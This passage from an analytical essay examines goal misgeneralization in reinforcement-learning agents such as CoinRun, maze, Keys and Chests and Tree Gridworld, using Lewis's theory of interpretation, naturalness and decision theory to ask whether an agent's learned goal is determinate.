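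*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards would lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in those the observer has seen. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Adding walls can reveal whether y is rewarding. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must be rewarding. With a discount of 0.8 per step, its reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of the reward at x.

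The tie between g and the marker is of this experimental kind, and Langosco and colleagues themselves connect it with goal misgeneralization.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads can recover the reward function, apart from its zero point and unit, to any desired precision. The experimenter finds the most and least rewarding squares, then offers the agent a choice between staying on some other square and a gamble between those two extremes. Adjusting the gamble until the agent is indifferent shows how rewarding that square is. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares.

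They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10×10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With mazes chosen at random, it was 0.97 at best.

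These results count against the idea that a tie in training shows a deep indeterminacy, but they rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the agent acts optimally, knows where its actions lead and has the same reward function in every environment. The maze agent may violate the last assumption, since its pull toward the cheese varies with the cheese's distance from the corner. The results also assume that rewards attach to states on the experimenter's list. If that list doesn't include the episode number, the procedure can't detect the delayed goal.

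Training behavior may provide even less evidence about the agent's goal when an action leads somewhere new. If stepping right from square 3 always led to square 4 in training, the agent's behavior there doesn't show how it would value stepping right from square 3 and landing on square 9. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this result. For many types of data, a reward function that fits the training environment perfectly can take any value for actions whose consequences have changed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what past behavior can reveal about an agent's behavior in new environments, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

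Most methods resolve this ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward function is left. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes the whole set of reward functions that fit. This resembles Lewis's cautious option of ascribing to Karl only what the tied interpretations agree on.

Newer work has applied similar methods to language models that act in gridworlds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that the usual assumptions about how an agent departs from optimal behavior are unlikely to hold for these models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a model that must fetch a key to pass through a locked door. It infers the model's values from its choices but estimates its beliefs about the current state separately, from its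 internal activations. The same behavior can fit different combinations of beliefs and desires, and the separate estimate of beliefs rules out some of them.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

The candidate goals so far have been distinct destinations, but in other experiments they differ by degree. One is Monster Gridworld, a 14×14 world that Shah and colleagues built with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gives a reward of 1. The monsters chase the agent, and a collision gives a reward of −1 unless the agent has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields give no reward. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

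Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. They then tested these agents on episodes of 200 steps, in which the agents often destroyed every monster with plenty of time left. In training, an agent that preferred shields only while monsters were present would have behaved nearly the same as one that always preferred them. The same is true of agents with preferences in between, such as a weak preference for shields when no monsters are around.

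In the long episodes, these agents collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps, but fewer shields than a constant preference would imply. Shah and colleagues place the goal these agents displayed "in the middle of the spectrum". Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of a randomly moving agent, so any agent's total includes some shields collected by accident.

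Even odds between two goals can mean that both fit the agent's behavior well or that both fit it badly. Suppose an agent faces ten forks with no monsters left, where one move leads toward a shield and another toward an apple, and it goes each way five times. With the 10 percent slip rate used above, the odds between "always prefer shields" and "prefer apples when there are no monsters" are 1:1, as they were in training. Both goals predicted the agent's moves well in training, but they predict these ten badly. The ten choices are about 88,000 times more probable if the agent finds the two moves equally attractive than if it has either goal. An observer who compared only the two goals at the ends of the range might conclude from the even odds that there was no fact about which one the agent had, even though the evidence is strongly against both.

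The average is consistent with several alternatives. The agent might value a shield at a fixed fraction of an apple. It might want shields in some contexts and apples in others, as the maze agent seems to with cheese and the corner. Or the agents might differ from one another, since the published curves average eight training runs, and some runs near each end could average to the same curve as eight runs in the middle.

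Individual choices would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose an episode ends when the agent picks up its first object, and the agent discounts rewards by 10 percent per step. If it takes the shield when the apple is five steps further away than the shield, but takes the apple when the difference is only four steps, then a shield is worth between 0.9⁵ and 0.9⁴ of an apple to the agent, or between 0.59 and 0.66. If the same fraction predicts its choices in other levels, that makes a good case for a single graded goal. If the fraction changes with how recently a monster was nearby, the agent's preferences depend on context.

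### An agent that cuts down its own training distribution

In Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, the agent creates the new situation itself by succeeding at its task, whereas in Monster Gridworld the experimenters created it by lengthening the episodes. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops in a 10×10 world with at most ten trees. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 percent with nine trees left, 22 percent with five and 9 percent with one. With none left, it is one in a million.

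The agent here learns continually, without episodes. At first it moves at random and rarely chops anything, so there are usually ten trees. At this stage, chopping faster serves both the goal of chopping as fast as possible and the goal of chopping sustainably. Once the agent is good at chopping, it destroys nearly every forest and gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave trees standing when they are scarce, and the forests recover. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forests never recovered.

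Ten goals of the form "chop only when more than k trees are left", with k from 0 to 9, illustrate this range. While ten trees stand, an agent with any of these goals would chop. If the agent deliberately chops when only six are left, this counts against every goal with k of 6 or more. Each further deliberate chop counts against one more goal, and if the agent fells the last tree on purpose, only k = 0 remains.

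Shah and colleagues measured something close to this. They took the policy at various points in training and ran it for 200 steps in separate worlds with a fixed number of trees. Its *affinity* for trees is 0 if it chops no more than a random agent would, and 1 if it chops as much as an agent that always heads for a tree:

affinity = (policy's reward − random agent's reward) / (greedy agent's reward − random agent's reward)

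Near the first peak in reward, the policy had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. At the end of training, its affinity was close to zero for one to six trees and rose sharply from seven, which corresponds to k = 6. Although this value lies inside the range, it can express a definite goal, "chop only when at least seven trees are left", rather than a compromise between two desires. Measuring affinity at different numbers of trees reveals this goal, which a single average would hide.

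The separate worlds matter because the agent is still learning in its own. Every step among scarce trees is both a test of the current policy and a piece of training that changes it. By the time an observer has watched enough steps to tell how the agent treats a nearly bare forest, the weights may have changed. Running a saved copy avoids this problem. (It is another question whether the agent at the peak wanted the wrong thing or simply had no way of knowing that the forest would stop growing back.)

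### Keys as means and as ends

Keys and Chests is a maze game in which the agent picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only chests give a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, and tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half were useless. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner.

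Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes it as collecting keys alongside opening chests, and adds that the agent ignored chests where keys were plentiful. "Ignored" is too strong, since the agent mostly postponed opening the chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a range of rival goals that give a reward of η for each chest and 1 − η for each key, where η is between 0 and 1. Even in mazes with many chests, pursuing these goals earns slightly less of the intended reward than pursuing the intended goal, because valuing keys for themselves makes the agent collect them somewhat too early. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 20-step detour reduces the reward from the chests that follow by only 2 percent.

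The small penalty also makes the behavior in the test mazes hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has three keys and can open the three chests in a maze after 10, 20 and 30 steps. A fourth key is 10 steps away in the other direction, so fetching it delays every chest by 20 steps. The detour is worthwhile for any η below about 0.94, so a key needs to be worth only about a seventeenth as much as a chest. An agent that makes every such detour therefore fits almost the whole range of goals, including those on which keys matter very little, even though it seems to value keys highly. An experimenter would need much longer detours or a steeper discount to narrow the range.

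So an intermediate goal can produce extreme behavior. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this for reward functions that confuse what is good in itself with what leads to it. In their example, an agent moves from an ordinary state to a stepping stone with reward −1, then to a final state with reward 20, and then back to the ordinary state. Suppose the agent has a 1 percent chance per step of getting from the ordinary state to the stepping stone. Going around the loop then averages about 0.19 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives the stepping stone +1, the loop appears to average about 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone appears to give 1. The best policy under the mistaken rewards is therefore to stay there forever, for a true reward of −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues show that any fixed degree of confusion,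 however slight, leads to this outcome if the final state is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

Their mistake is in the reward function, whereas the agents in Keys and Chests were trained on the correct one. But the agent that kept reaching for the keys on display was stuck on a means in much the same way. Training can also give a key some of the value of the chest it opens. Picking up a key tends to raise the critic's estimate of future reward, which makes the agent more likely to pick up keys even though keys themselves earn no reward.

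This value can persist despite some evidence against it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game, ordinary training kept producing agents that hoarded keys until around 10 percent of the training mazes had more keys than chests. The researchers found it hard to define a single rival goal for these agents, so they reported the average number of keys the agents carried. The test mazes had at most three chests, so an agent with more than three keys was probably giving keys too much priority.

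Better experiments could narrow the range for η, but probably not to a single number. The flight-booking program stores its weights, so there is a fact about whether one of them is 1 or 0.999, even if the difference would rarely affect a booking. A network that plays Keys and Chests stores no such number for keys, and since it doesn't follow any η perfectly, the value that fits best will depend on which mazes the experimenter chooses. So there may be no fact about whether a key is worth 0.10 or 0.11 of a chest to the network. This indeterminacy is mild, because on every value that fits, the agent could still want keys for more than the chests they open.

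## Were the rival goals equally natural during training?

When two goals call for the same moves, watching an agent leaves the odds between them wherever the observer first set them. An observer can still favor the more natural goal, as Lewis does with addition and quaddition. The argument for indeterminacy therefore has to assume that the rival goals are equally natural, and not only that they fit the agent's behavior equally well. People judge naturalness by at least four standards, which can rank the same two goals differently:

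- Objective similarity: a goal is more natural if the outcomes that satisfy it really resemble one another more, whatever anyone happens to care about.
- Brevity: a goal is more natural if people can state it in fewer words.
- Simplicity for the network: a goal is more natural if the network can pursue it using fewer or simpler features of its input.
- Frequency: a goal is more natural if training produces it more often.

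Lewis had objective similarity in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that on this view, some properties would still have been more natural than others if intelligent life had never existed. Simplicity for the network and frequency both concern inductive bias, since the features a network computes easily partly explain why training produces some goals more often than others.

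### Coins before noon, walls after

Suppose an agent trains only in the mornings. The goal "touch the coin before noon and the end wall after noon" then fits everything it did in training, but ranks below "touch the coin" by all four standards. Touching a coin at eleven and a wall at one have less in common than touching two coins, and the description is longer. If nothing on the screen shows the time, the network can't compute the goal, so training never produces it. If the screen shows a clock, the network could learn to read it, but doing so would take extra computation and earn no extra reward.

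Brevity is the least secure of the four. If "coll" means a coin before noon or a wall after noon, then "touch the coll" is as short as "touch the coin". Someone who grew up with "coll" and its counterpart "woin", which means a wall before noon or a coin after noon, would have to describe our ordinary goal as "touch the coll before noon and the woin after". Lewis noticed that anyone can likewise state a whole scientific theory in one short axiom by inventing the right predicate. He therefore compares only formulations whose basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties, so judging brevity requires first judging which properties are natural. English is still a rough guide, because Lewis thinks any language must have words mostly for properties that are not too unnatural.

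Measuring naturalness by the length of a property's definition in perfectly natural terms may not separate the rival goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Ted Sider's worry that "green" and "grue" may both have only infinitely long definitions in terms of fundamental physics, which would make them equally natural. "Grue" is a made-up property that applies to green things observed before a certain time and to blue things not observed before then. A coin in a video game is at least as far from fundamental physics as the color green, so the measure, taken literally, might not rank "coin" above "coll". We can still say that coins resemble one another more than colls do, but that relies on a judgment of similarity rather than a calculation.

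### Coin or right, cheese or corner

"Touch the coin" and "move right" are both ordinary goals, and neither changes partway through the day. Any two coins in CoinRun look alike and end the level when the agent touches them, and any two steps to the right share a direction. Which pair is more alike depends on which respects matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of similarity vary with context in this way. For example, people sometimes compare one another mostly by psychology and sometimes mostly by bodily features.

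Lewis thinks a property is more natural if it belongs only to well-demarcated things, which slightly favors the intended goals. In his example, density and chemistry change abruptly at the boundary of a cat called Bruce, but not at the boundary of a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter a few steps behind Bruce. A piece of cheese in a maze stands out from its surroundings, and touching it has effects, while the top-right corner is an open square much like any other. In CoinRun, demarcation favors the coin over "move right" but not over "touch the end wall", because the end wall is as well demarcated as the coin.

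Another consideration favors the rival goals. In the encyclopedia's examples, being made entirely of carbon dioxide molecules is more natural than being a cappuccino, although people have more use for the idea of a cappuccino. Cheese is more like a cappuccino, whereas the rival goals involve direction and location, which are basic to any description of space. Neither this consideration nor the previous one seems strong enough to settle the ranking.

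In CoinRun, moving right is more clearly the simpler goal if simplicity is judged by what the network has to do. A network can make moving right more probable whatever is on the screen, and use the picture only to deal with obstacles. To pursue a coin wherever it is, the network also has to detect a small object, determine which side the object is on, and sometimes turn around. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that use simpler features, or features that the network's inductive bias favors. They also expected the learned goals to be *denser* than the intended one, meaning that the agent can make progress on them more often. An agent can move right at almost every step, but it touches only one coin per level.

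The difference is probably smaller in the maze, because the network has to find a route whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. The goals differ only in how the network picks its destination, since it can select the corner by position but has to detect the cheese, which may be anywhere.

| Standard | Coin or moving right | Cheese or top-right corner | Coins, or coins before noon and walls after |
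|---|---|---|---|
| Objective similarity | unclear | unclear, perhaps cheese | coins |
| Brevity in English | about equal | about equal | coins |
| Simplicity for the network | moving right | probably the corner | coins |
| Frequency, when training never separates the two | moving right | corner | coins |

The bottom row depends on the training levels. Placing the coin randomly in a few of them was enough to make most CoinRun agents pursue it, although this did not change how much coins resemble one another.

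If two goals were otherwise exactly tied, even a slight difference in naturalness would matter. By Lewis's reasoning about quaddition, the cheese's clearer boundary might then be enough to make the cheese what the maze agent wanted. That conclusion would depend heavily on a comparison that nobody knows how to make precisely. Lewis allowed for some trade-off between naturalness and the other constraints. Elliott adds that Lewis didn't expect ordinary psychology to have a definite answer in every unusual case, and so accepted some indeterminacy. For pairs such as "touch the coin" and "move right", the premise of equal naturalness is therefore hard to either refute or establish by Lewis's standard.

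### The yellow gem and the red line

Some of the best evidence about inductive bias comes from an experiment in which location favored neither goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in mazes. They tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" had required the same moves throughout training, but in the test they required different ones. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

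Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent, which seems to prefer color over shape, often couldn't see the line. The game shrinks each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before passing it to the network, and this shrinking made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20 percent of the time.

An agent with no preference would therefore still choose the gem more often. If it goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither, it will choose the gem 65 percent of the time, which is 50 percent plus half of the 30-point difference in visibility. With 102 trials, the standard error is about 5 points, so 89 percent still suggests a real preference. It is less clear that the preference was for color over shape. Even visible objects typically covered only one to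 four pixels, and a line two pixels long has almost no shape to detect, so color may have been almost the only feature the network could use.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the test in 5×5 mazes without dead ends, using pure colors and redrawn objects whose shapes stayed visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the *random seed*, which determines the network's starting weights and training levels. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels. Competent agents reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so choosing an object 80 percent of the time counted as a full preference for it.

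Most agents again strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents simply ranked color above shape, they should have chosen the green line no more often than the red one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how screens produce yellow. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. If it learned to use the green grid, a red line wouldn't show up there, so the agent would go to the yellow gem as if it cared about color. A green line would look the same in that grid as the yellow line from training, so the agent would go to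 it as if it cared about shape. The same agent would then seem to have opposite preferences in the two tests.

To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between the lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line. But the explanation is incomplete, because one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that its choices depended on both color and shape. The researchers trained another 100 agents on a red line, which appears only in the red grid. A yellow line looks identical in that grid, so these agents should have preferred it to a red gem. But roughly half pursued each object, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain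 why.

The experiment also shows that a goal can look gerrymandered in English without being gerrymandered for the network. "Reach something yellow, green, cyan or white" sounds like an arbitrary list, but all four colors have high values in the green grid, so the network can pick them out using one number per pixel. English has a short word for yellow partly because of how human eyes work. People can't distinguish light of a single yellow wavelength from a mixture of red and green light.

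"Reach what is bright in red" and "reach what is bright in green" may be the most evenly matched rivals in any of these experiments. On black backgrounds, both goals fit every training maze. They are equally short to describe, equally easy for the network to compute, and seem equally natural. Training produces agents of each kind about equally often. Yet many individual agents clearly favor one color when offered both, so the even split across agents doesn't make each agent's goal indeterminate. Equal naturalness supports indeterminacy only if the agent's dispositions also don't favor either goal.

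### Shape over color

Brown and Young's 108 maze agents, each trained on one target or two in succession, usually gave more weight to shape than to color. Each object filled 16×16 pixels, so the network could easily detect its shape.

Each object received a score from each agent's choices, using the Elo system from chess. In this system, the probability of choosing object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

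If A's score is 400 points higher than B's, for example, the agent should choose A about 91 percent of the time. These scores correctly predicted 89.73 percent of held-out preferences, not counting near ties. But they came from the agent's behavior on other test pairs, so their success doesn't show that anyone could have worked them out from how natural the goals were.

Even within one experiment, the preference for shape over color depended on the particular shape and color. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had less influence than any other trained feature, and agents trained on black targets generalized by shape instead.

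To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young fitted a model that adds up values for an object's color and shape. Training on a target raises the values of its features, and some features gain value faster than others. Their relative strengths are about 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The model also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. If all values start at zero, the prediction for any new object is

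value of object / value of target = similarity(object, target) / similarity(target, target)

where the similarity of two objects is the sum of the fitted similarities between their features. For a red cross compared with itself, this is 4.5 + 8.9 − 2 × 0.4, or about 12.6. Its similarity to a blue cross is about 7.9 and to a red ring about 3.1. After training on red crosses, a blue cross should thus be worth about 63 percent as much as a red cross, and a red ring about 25 percent. After training on red diamonds, a blue diamond should be worth about 42 percent as much as the target, and a red ring about 47 percent. The same similarities therefore favor shape in one case and color in the other.

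This comes close to a numerical measure of naturalness, but it measures only the similarities that affect how this type of network learns. A different network would probably give different numbers, so the numbers don't measure naturalness in Lewis's sense, however well they predict behavior.

Earlier training also affected the results. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. Another agent, trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Since it could already find the new target by color, it had less need to learn the shape. Two agents can therefore do equally well on the same final task and still have different preferences when color and shape no longer appear together.

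Across all 298 agents, including some trained with other objects present, Brown and Young's model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 79 percent of cases. A version that ignored the first stage of training was right in 72 percent of cases, and one that included both stages but ignored their order was right in almost 79 percent. So earlier targets clearly affect an agent's preferences, but the order of the targets makes only a small difference overall, mostly when the two share a feature.

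A fixed preference in networks for color over shape, or for shape over color, can't explain both the experiments with yellow lines and those with crosses and diamonds. The experiments differed in picture size, network design, training history and target colors. Yellow appears in two of the network's three color grids, while red and blue appear in only one each. Any of these differences may affect which features a network learns to use. The random seed also matters. Brown and Young trained each sequence with only one seed, so they can't say how much any particular agent's preferences were due to luck, although their many similar sequences partly make up for this.

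A defender of Lewis could still say that objective naturalness is fixed. If a line covers only two pixels, "reach the line" may be a highly natural goal even if the network can't learn it from the picture. That reply preserves the ranking of goals by naturalness, but then the ranking can't explain which goals networks learn.

### Making the intended goal easier to learn

If frequency measures naturalness, designers can make the same goal more or less natural by changing how they train the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by varying the share of levels that distinguish the rival goals and the method for choosing levels. In one of their games, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, so the rival goal was reaching the dish.

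With ordinary training, agents in the corner game kept going to the corner until about 10 percent of levels distinguished the two goals. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough to make agents pursue the cheese. The share needed to overcome a rival goal roughly measures how strongly training favors that goal, and by this measure training favors the corner much more than the dish. This is probably because the network has to detect the dish, just as it has to detect the cheese, while the corner is always in the same place. Neither brevity nor Lewis's standard gives reason to expect such a large difference.

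The researchers also tried training methods based on *regret*, which is how much less an agent earns in a level than the best possible policy would. Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 in every level. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 if it finds the cheese there, and 0.9 if the cheese is elsewhere and it never finds it. The methods store and reuse levels where estimated regret is high, so an agent that ignores the cheese can be trained many times on the rare levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

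In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when just 1 percent of the original levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version made new levels by editing stored ones and was given the best possible score for each. Its agents pursued the intended goal in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. A version that estimated the best score instead did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. High scores are rare there when chests are few, so the method underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best score.

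The regret-based methods changed which levels the agents met, and so changed the evidence against the rival goal. Their effect therefore can't be attributed only to a different inductive bias. An agent that has repeatedly missed cheese away from the corner has a different history from one that rarely met such a level. On Lewis's theory, the principle of charity requires us to take that history into account, even if the cheese and the corner are just as natural as before. By contrast, training agents on the same kinds of mazes with different random seeds shows how preferences can vary without any change in which goals earn reward.

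### From what training favors to what the agent wants

Inductive bias helps explain why an agent has one policy and not another, but the goal that training favors isn't necessarily the right one to ascribe to the agent. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization with human evolution, which favored people who had more descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants. Reproductive success may help explain why people want food without being something they want.

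On Elliott's account of Lewis, we assign contents to mental states much as we assign numbers to temperatures, to keep track of how the states relate to one another and to behavior. Two pans of water can both be at 60 degrees even if one has warmed up and the other has cooled down. Likewise, two networks could have the same goal even if training produced it easily in one and only by luck in the other. Causes do matter to content when they act on the finished agent, as in perception, but the training that set the agent's weights is a different process.

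The outliers among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents show that an agent can have a preference that training rarely produces. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. Someone who knew only how often training produces this preference should have given odds of 511 to 1 against it in any particular agent, but the agent's behavior can change those odds. At the slip rate assumed in the gridworld calculation, each move that favors one goal over the other multiplies that goal's odds by 37, so two such moves toward the gem would make the unusual preference more likely than not. It would make no sense to insist that this agent really wants the yellow line because the other 511 don't share its preference for the gem.

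There is still good reason to link what training favors to what the agent wants, because the feature that makes a policy easy to learn often also guides the finished policy. If a network learns to find a yellow line because its early weights respond strongly to green, and the trained network still relies on green, then how it learned explains what it responds to now. Inductive bias then suggests which features to look for inside the network and which tests to run, as well as providing a base rate. The link fails when whatever made a goal easy to learn doesn't guide the finished policy. For example, moving right may be easy to learn because it offers frequent progress, but that doesn't mean the CoinRun agent wants frequent progress.

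Lewis's principle of charity allows a more direct link between how often training produces a goal and whether ascribing it is correct. The principle concerns which "inductive biases and basic values" we may reasonably ascribe to someone who has lived a certain life. If we judged networks by the standards of their own kind, the goals that training usually produces could count as reasonable for an agent with that history. Their frequency would then help make the ascription correct, as well as being evidence for it. This would also explain why the ranking of goals can differ between types of network, since what is reasonable for one type need not be for another.

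The proposal again depends on which networks belong to the same kind. For the agent that preferred the white gem, the kind might be all networks trained on white lines, all networks of the same design, or only those that start from similar weights. Each choice could make a different goal typical. Even if we could settle on a kind, on Elliott's reading of Lewis we can use charity only to choose between goals that fit the agent equally well. If CoinRun agents usually learn to move right, charity could make "move right" the default goal to ascribe to them, but that would still be the wrong ascription for an unusual agent that turns around and fetches the coin.

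## A wrong goal or a mistaken agent?

If an agent runs past a displaced coin, we can conclude that it doesn't want the coin only if we assume it knows where the coin is. A thirsty person who walks past a hidden well still wants water. An agent's behavior is evidence about its beliefs and desires together, so an interpreter can defend almost any desire by attributing the right beliefs to the agent.

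Suppose the coin lies on square 1 of the five-square corridor. An agent starts on square 3, two steps from either end, and the episode stops when it reaches one of them. One agent values only the right end. Another values only the coin, but its credence (degree of belief) is 0.9 that the coin is at the right end and 0.1 that it is on square 1, where the picture shows it.

| Agent | Expected value of going right | Expected value of going left |
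|---|---|---|
| Values only the right end, at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Values only the coin, at 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both agents go right, as do many others with mixed desires. If an agent values the coin at 1 and the right end at r, and has credence p that the coin is at the right end, then going right is worth p + r and going left is worth 1 − p, so it goes right whenever r is greater than 1 − 2p. An agent that is certain the coin is on square 1 (p = 0) goes right only if it values the right end more than the coin. An agent with p = 0.9 goes right even if it somewhat dislikes the right end.

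The principle of charity doesn't rule out ascribing to the agent a mistaken belief about where the coin is, even though such a mistake may seem too unreasonable when the coin is in plain view. In all ten thousand training corridors, the coin was on square 5 and also where the picture showed it. These two generalizations first conflict when the coin is on square 1, and training gives the agent no reason to trust one over the other. People would trust their eyes because they have seen many objects in unexpected places, but the agent never has.

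### What choices can fix

Lewis hoped that decision theory would largely separate beliefs from desires, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that it can't. They imagine an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla and tries to deduce what she believes and wants. The best argument that the interpreter can succeed, which they find in Lewis and Davidson, relies on a *representation theorem*, a proof that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, they determine probabilities and utilities that make her choices maximize expected utility.

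The theorem Lewis and Davidson used, for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, doesn't derive a single set of probabilities from an agent's preferences. In general, preferences fix only the product of an outcome's probability and its utility. For example, suppose one agent thinks a level is equally likely to end at the coin, worth 1, or on a saw, worth −1. Another thinks the coin is three times as likely as the saw, but values the coin at 2/3 and the saw at −2. For both agents, the product is 0.5 for the coin and −0.5 for the saw, and they rank every combination of these outcomes in the same order.

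In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, Karla may think that a successful career and snow in Copenhagen are more likely together than a successful career and snow in London, or she may think the reverse. Even an interpreter who knew every choice she is disposed to make couldn't tell from her preferences which she thinks, so more testing wouldn't help.

They consider three ways to strengthen the theory, each of which has a cost:

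- Leonard Savage's theory gives unique probabilities but requires preferences about impossible acts. One such act would have the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives another 200,000 years. No ordinary person has all the preferences that the theory requires.
- Another theory adds facts about which of two things Karla is more confident of. An interpreter can't read these facts off her choices.
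- A third adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice would reveal which conditional she prefers.

Naturalness doesn't help, because neither of Karla's possible opinions about snow is more natural than the other. To apply charity, the interpreter would need to know how Karla understands her evidence and what she believed before she had any. Lewis's credo was that such a tie would only show that some constraints remain undiscovered. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider it "foolhardy" to hope so. They assume from the start that there is a fact about what Karla believes, so they don't conclude that her beliefs are indeterminate. Someone who rejects this assumption could use the same result to argue for indeterminacy.

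The result is only a limited problem for the distinction between wanting the coin and wanting the wall, because all the tied sets of probabilities and utilities represent the same preferences. If an agent would rather have a coin with no wall than a wall with no coin, every set reflects this. The sets differ in the strength of desire and the degree of confidence they assign to the agent.

The difficulty for the corridor agent comes a step earlier, in inferring its preferences from its movements. The two agents in the table have opposite preferences about coins and right ends, but make the same movement. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson remark that Lewis said little about this step, apart from suggesting that an interpreter might learn preferences from "raw behaviour". Amin and Singh's method for recovering rewards avoids the problem by assuming that the agent knows where its actions lead.

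### A coin the agent may not recognize

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might fail to recognize a coin outside its usual place. If so, a CoinRun agent could have the goal of getting coins and still run past most coins that have been moved.

At practically every step of ordinary training, the coin was somewhere to the agent's right. If the agent wants the coin and has learned that the coin is always further right, it will run past displaced coins, continue through a permeable end wall, and jump against a solid one while a coin is in view behind it. This belief fits everything the agent did in the tests and everything it experienced in training.

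However, nothing the agent sees seems to change its supposed belief that the coin is further right. In Shah and colleagues' test, making the coin invisible hardly changed how often agents reached it, and the critic's value estimates in Langosco and colleagues' network didn't depend on the coin either. If neither a visible coin nor a bare wall can change where an agent expects the coin to be, then "it wants the coin and always expects it further right" adds a desire and a belief without predicting anything that "it wants to get as far right as possible" doesn't.

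An agent with a more ordinary mistaken belief would behave differently. Suppose the corridor agent with a credence of 0.9 could keep moving after it reached square 5. If it found no coin there, it should lower its credence in square 5 to 0, raise its credence in square 1 to 1, and turn around. A CoinRun agent without memory can't recall what it found a moment ago, but it can see the bare wall in front of it. The original agent stayed at the wall in the episode that Armstrong and colleagues describe, so explaining its behavior by a mistaken belief requires the stubborn version of that belief. On Lewis's theory, beliefs should respond to evidence in a roughly reasonable way, so a wrong goal is the better explanation in CoinRun unless the network can't detect a coin away from the wall.

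The maze agent trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region can detect cheese elsewhere, since some of its channels track the cheese all over the maze. If it makes a mistake, it does so later in the network. In training, high activity in channel 121, which makes the agent go up, almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) proposes that the final layers still respond to high activity as if this were true in other mazes, where it is often false. The further the cheese is from the top-right corner, the less often the channel indicates the right path.

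Setting the channel to zero helped the agent find cheese at the bottom right, as one would expect if the channel carried false information about the cheese. The edited agent found cheese that the original had missed in 15.7 percent of the 1,000 mazes tested, and missed cheese that the original had found in only 3.5 percent.

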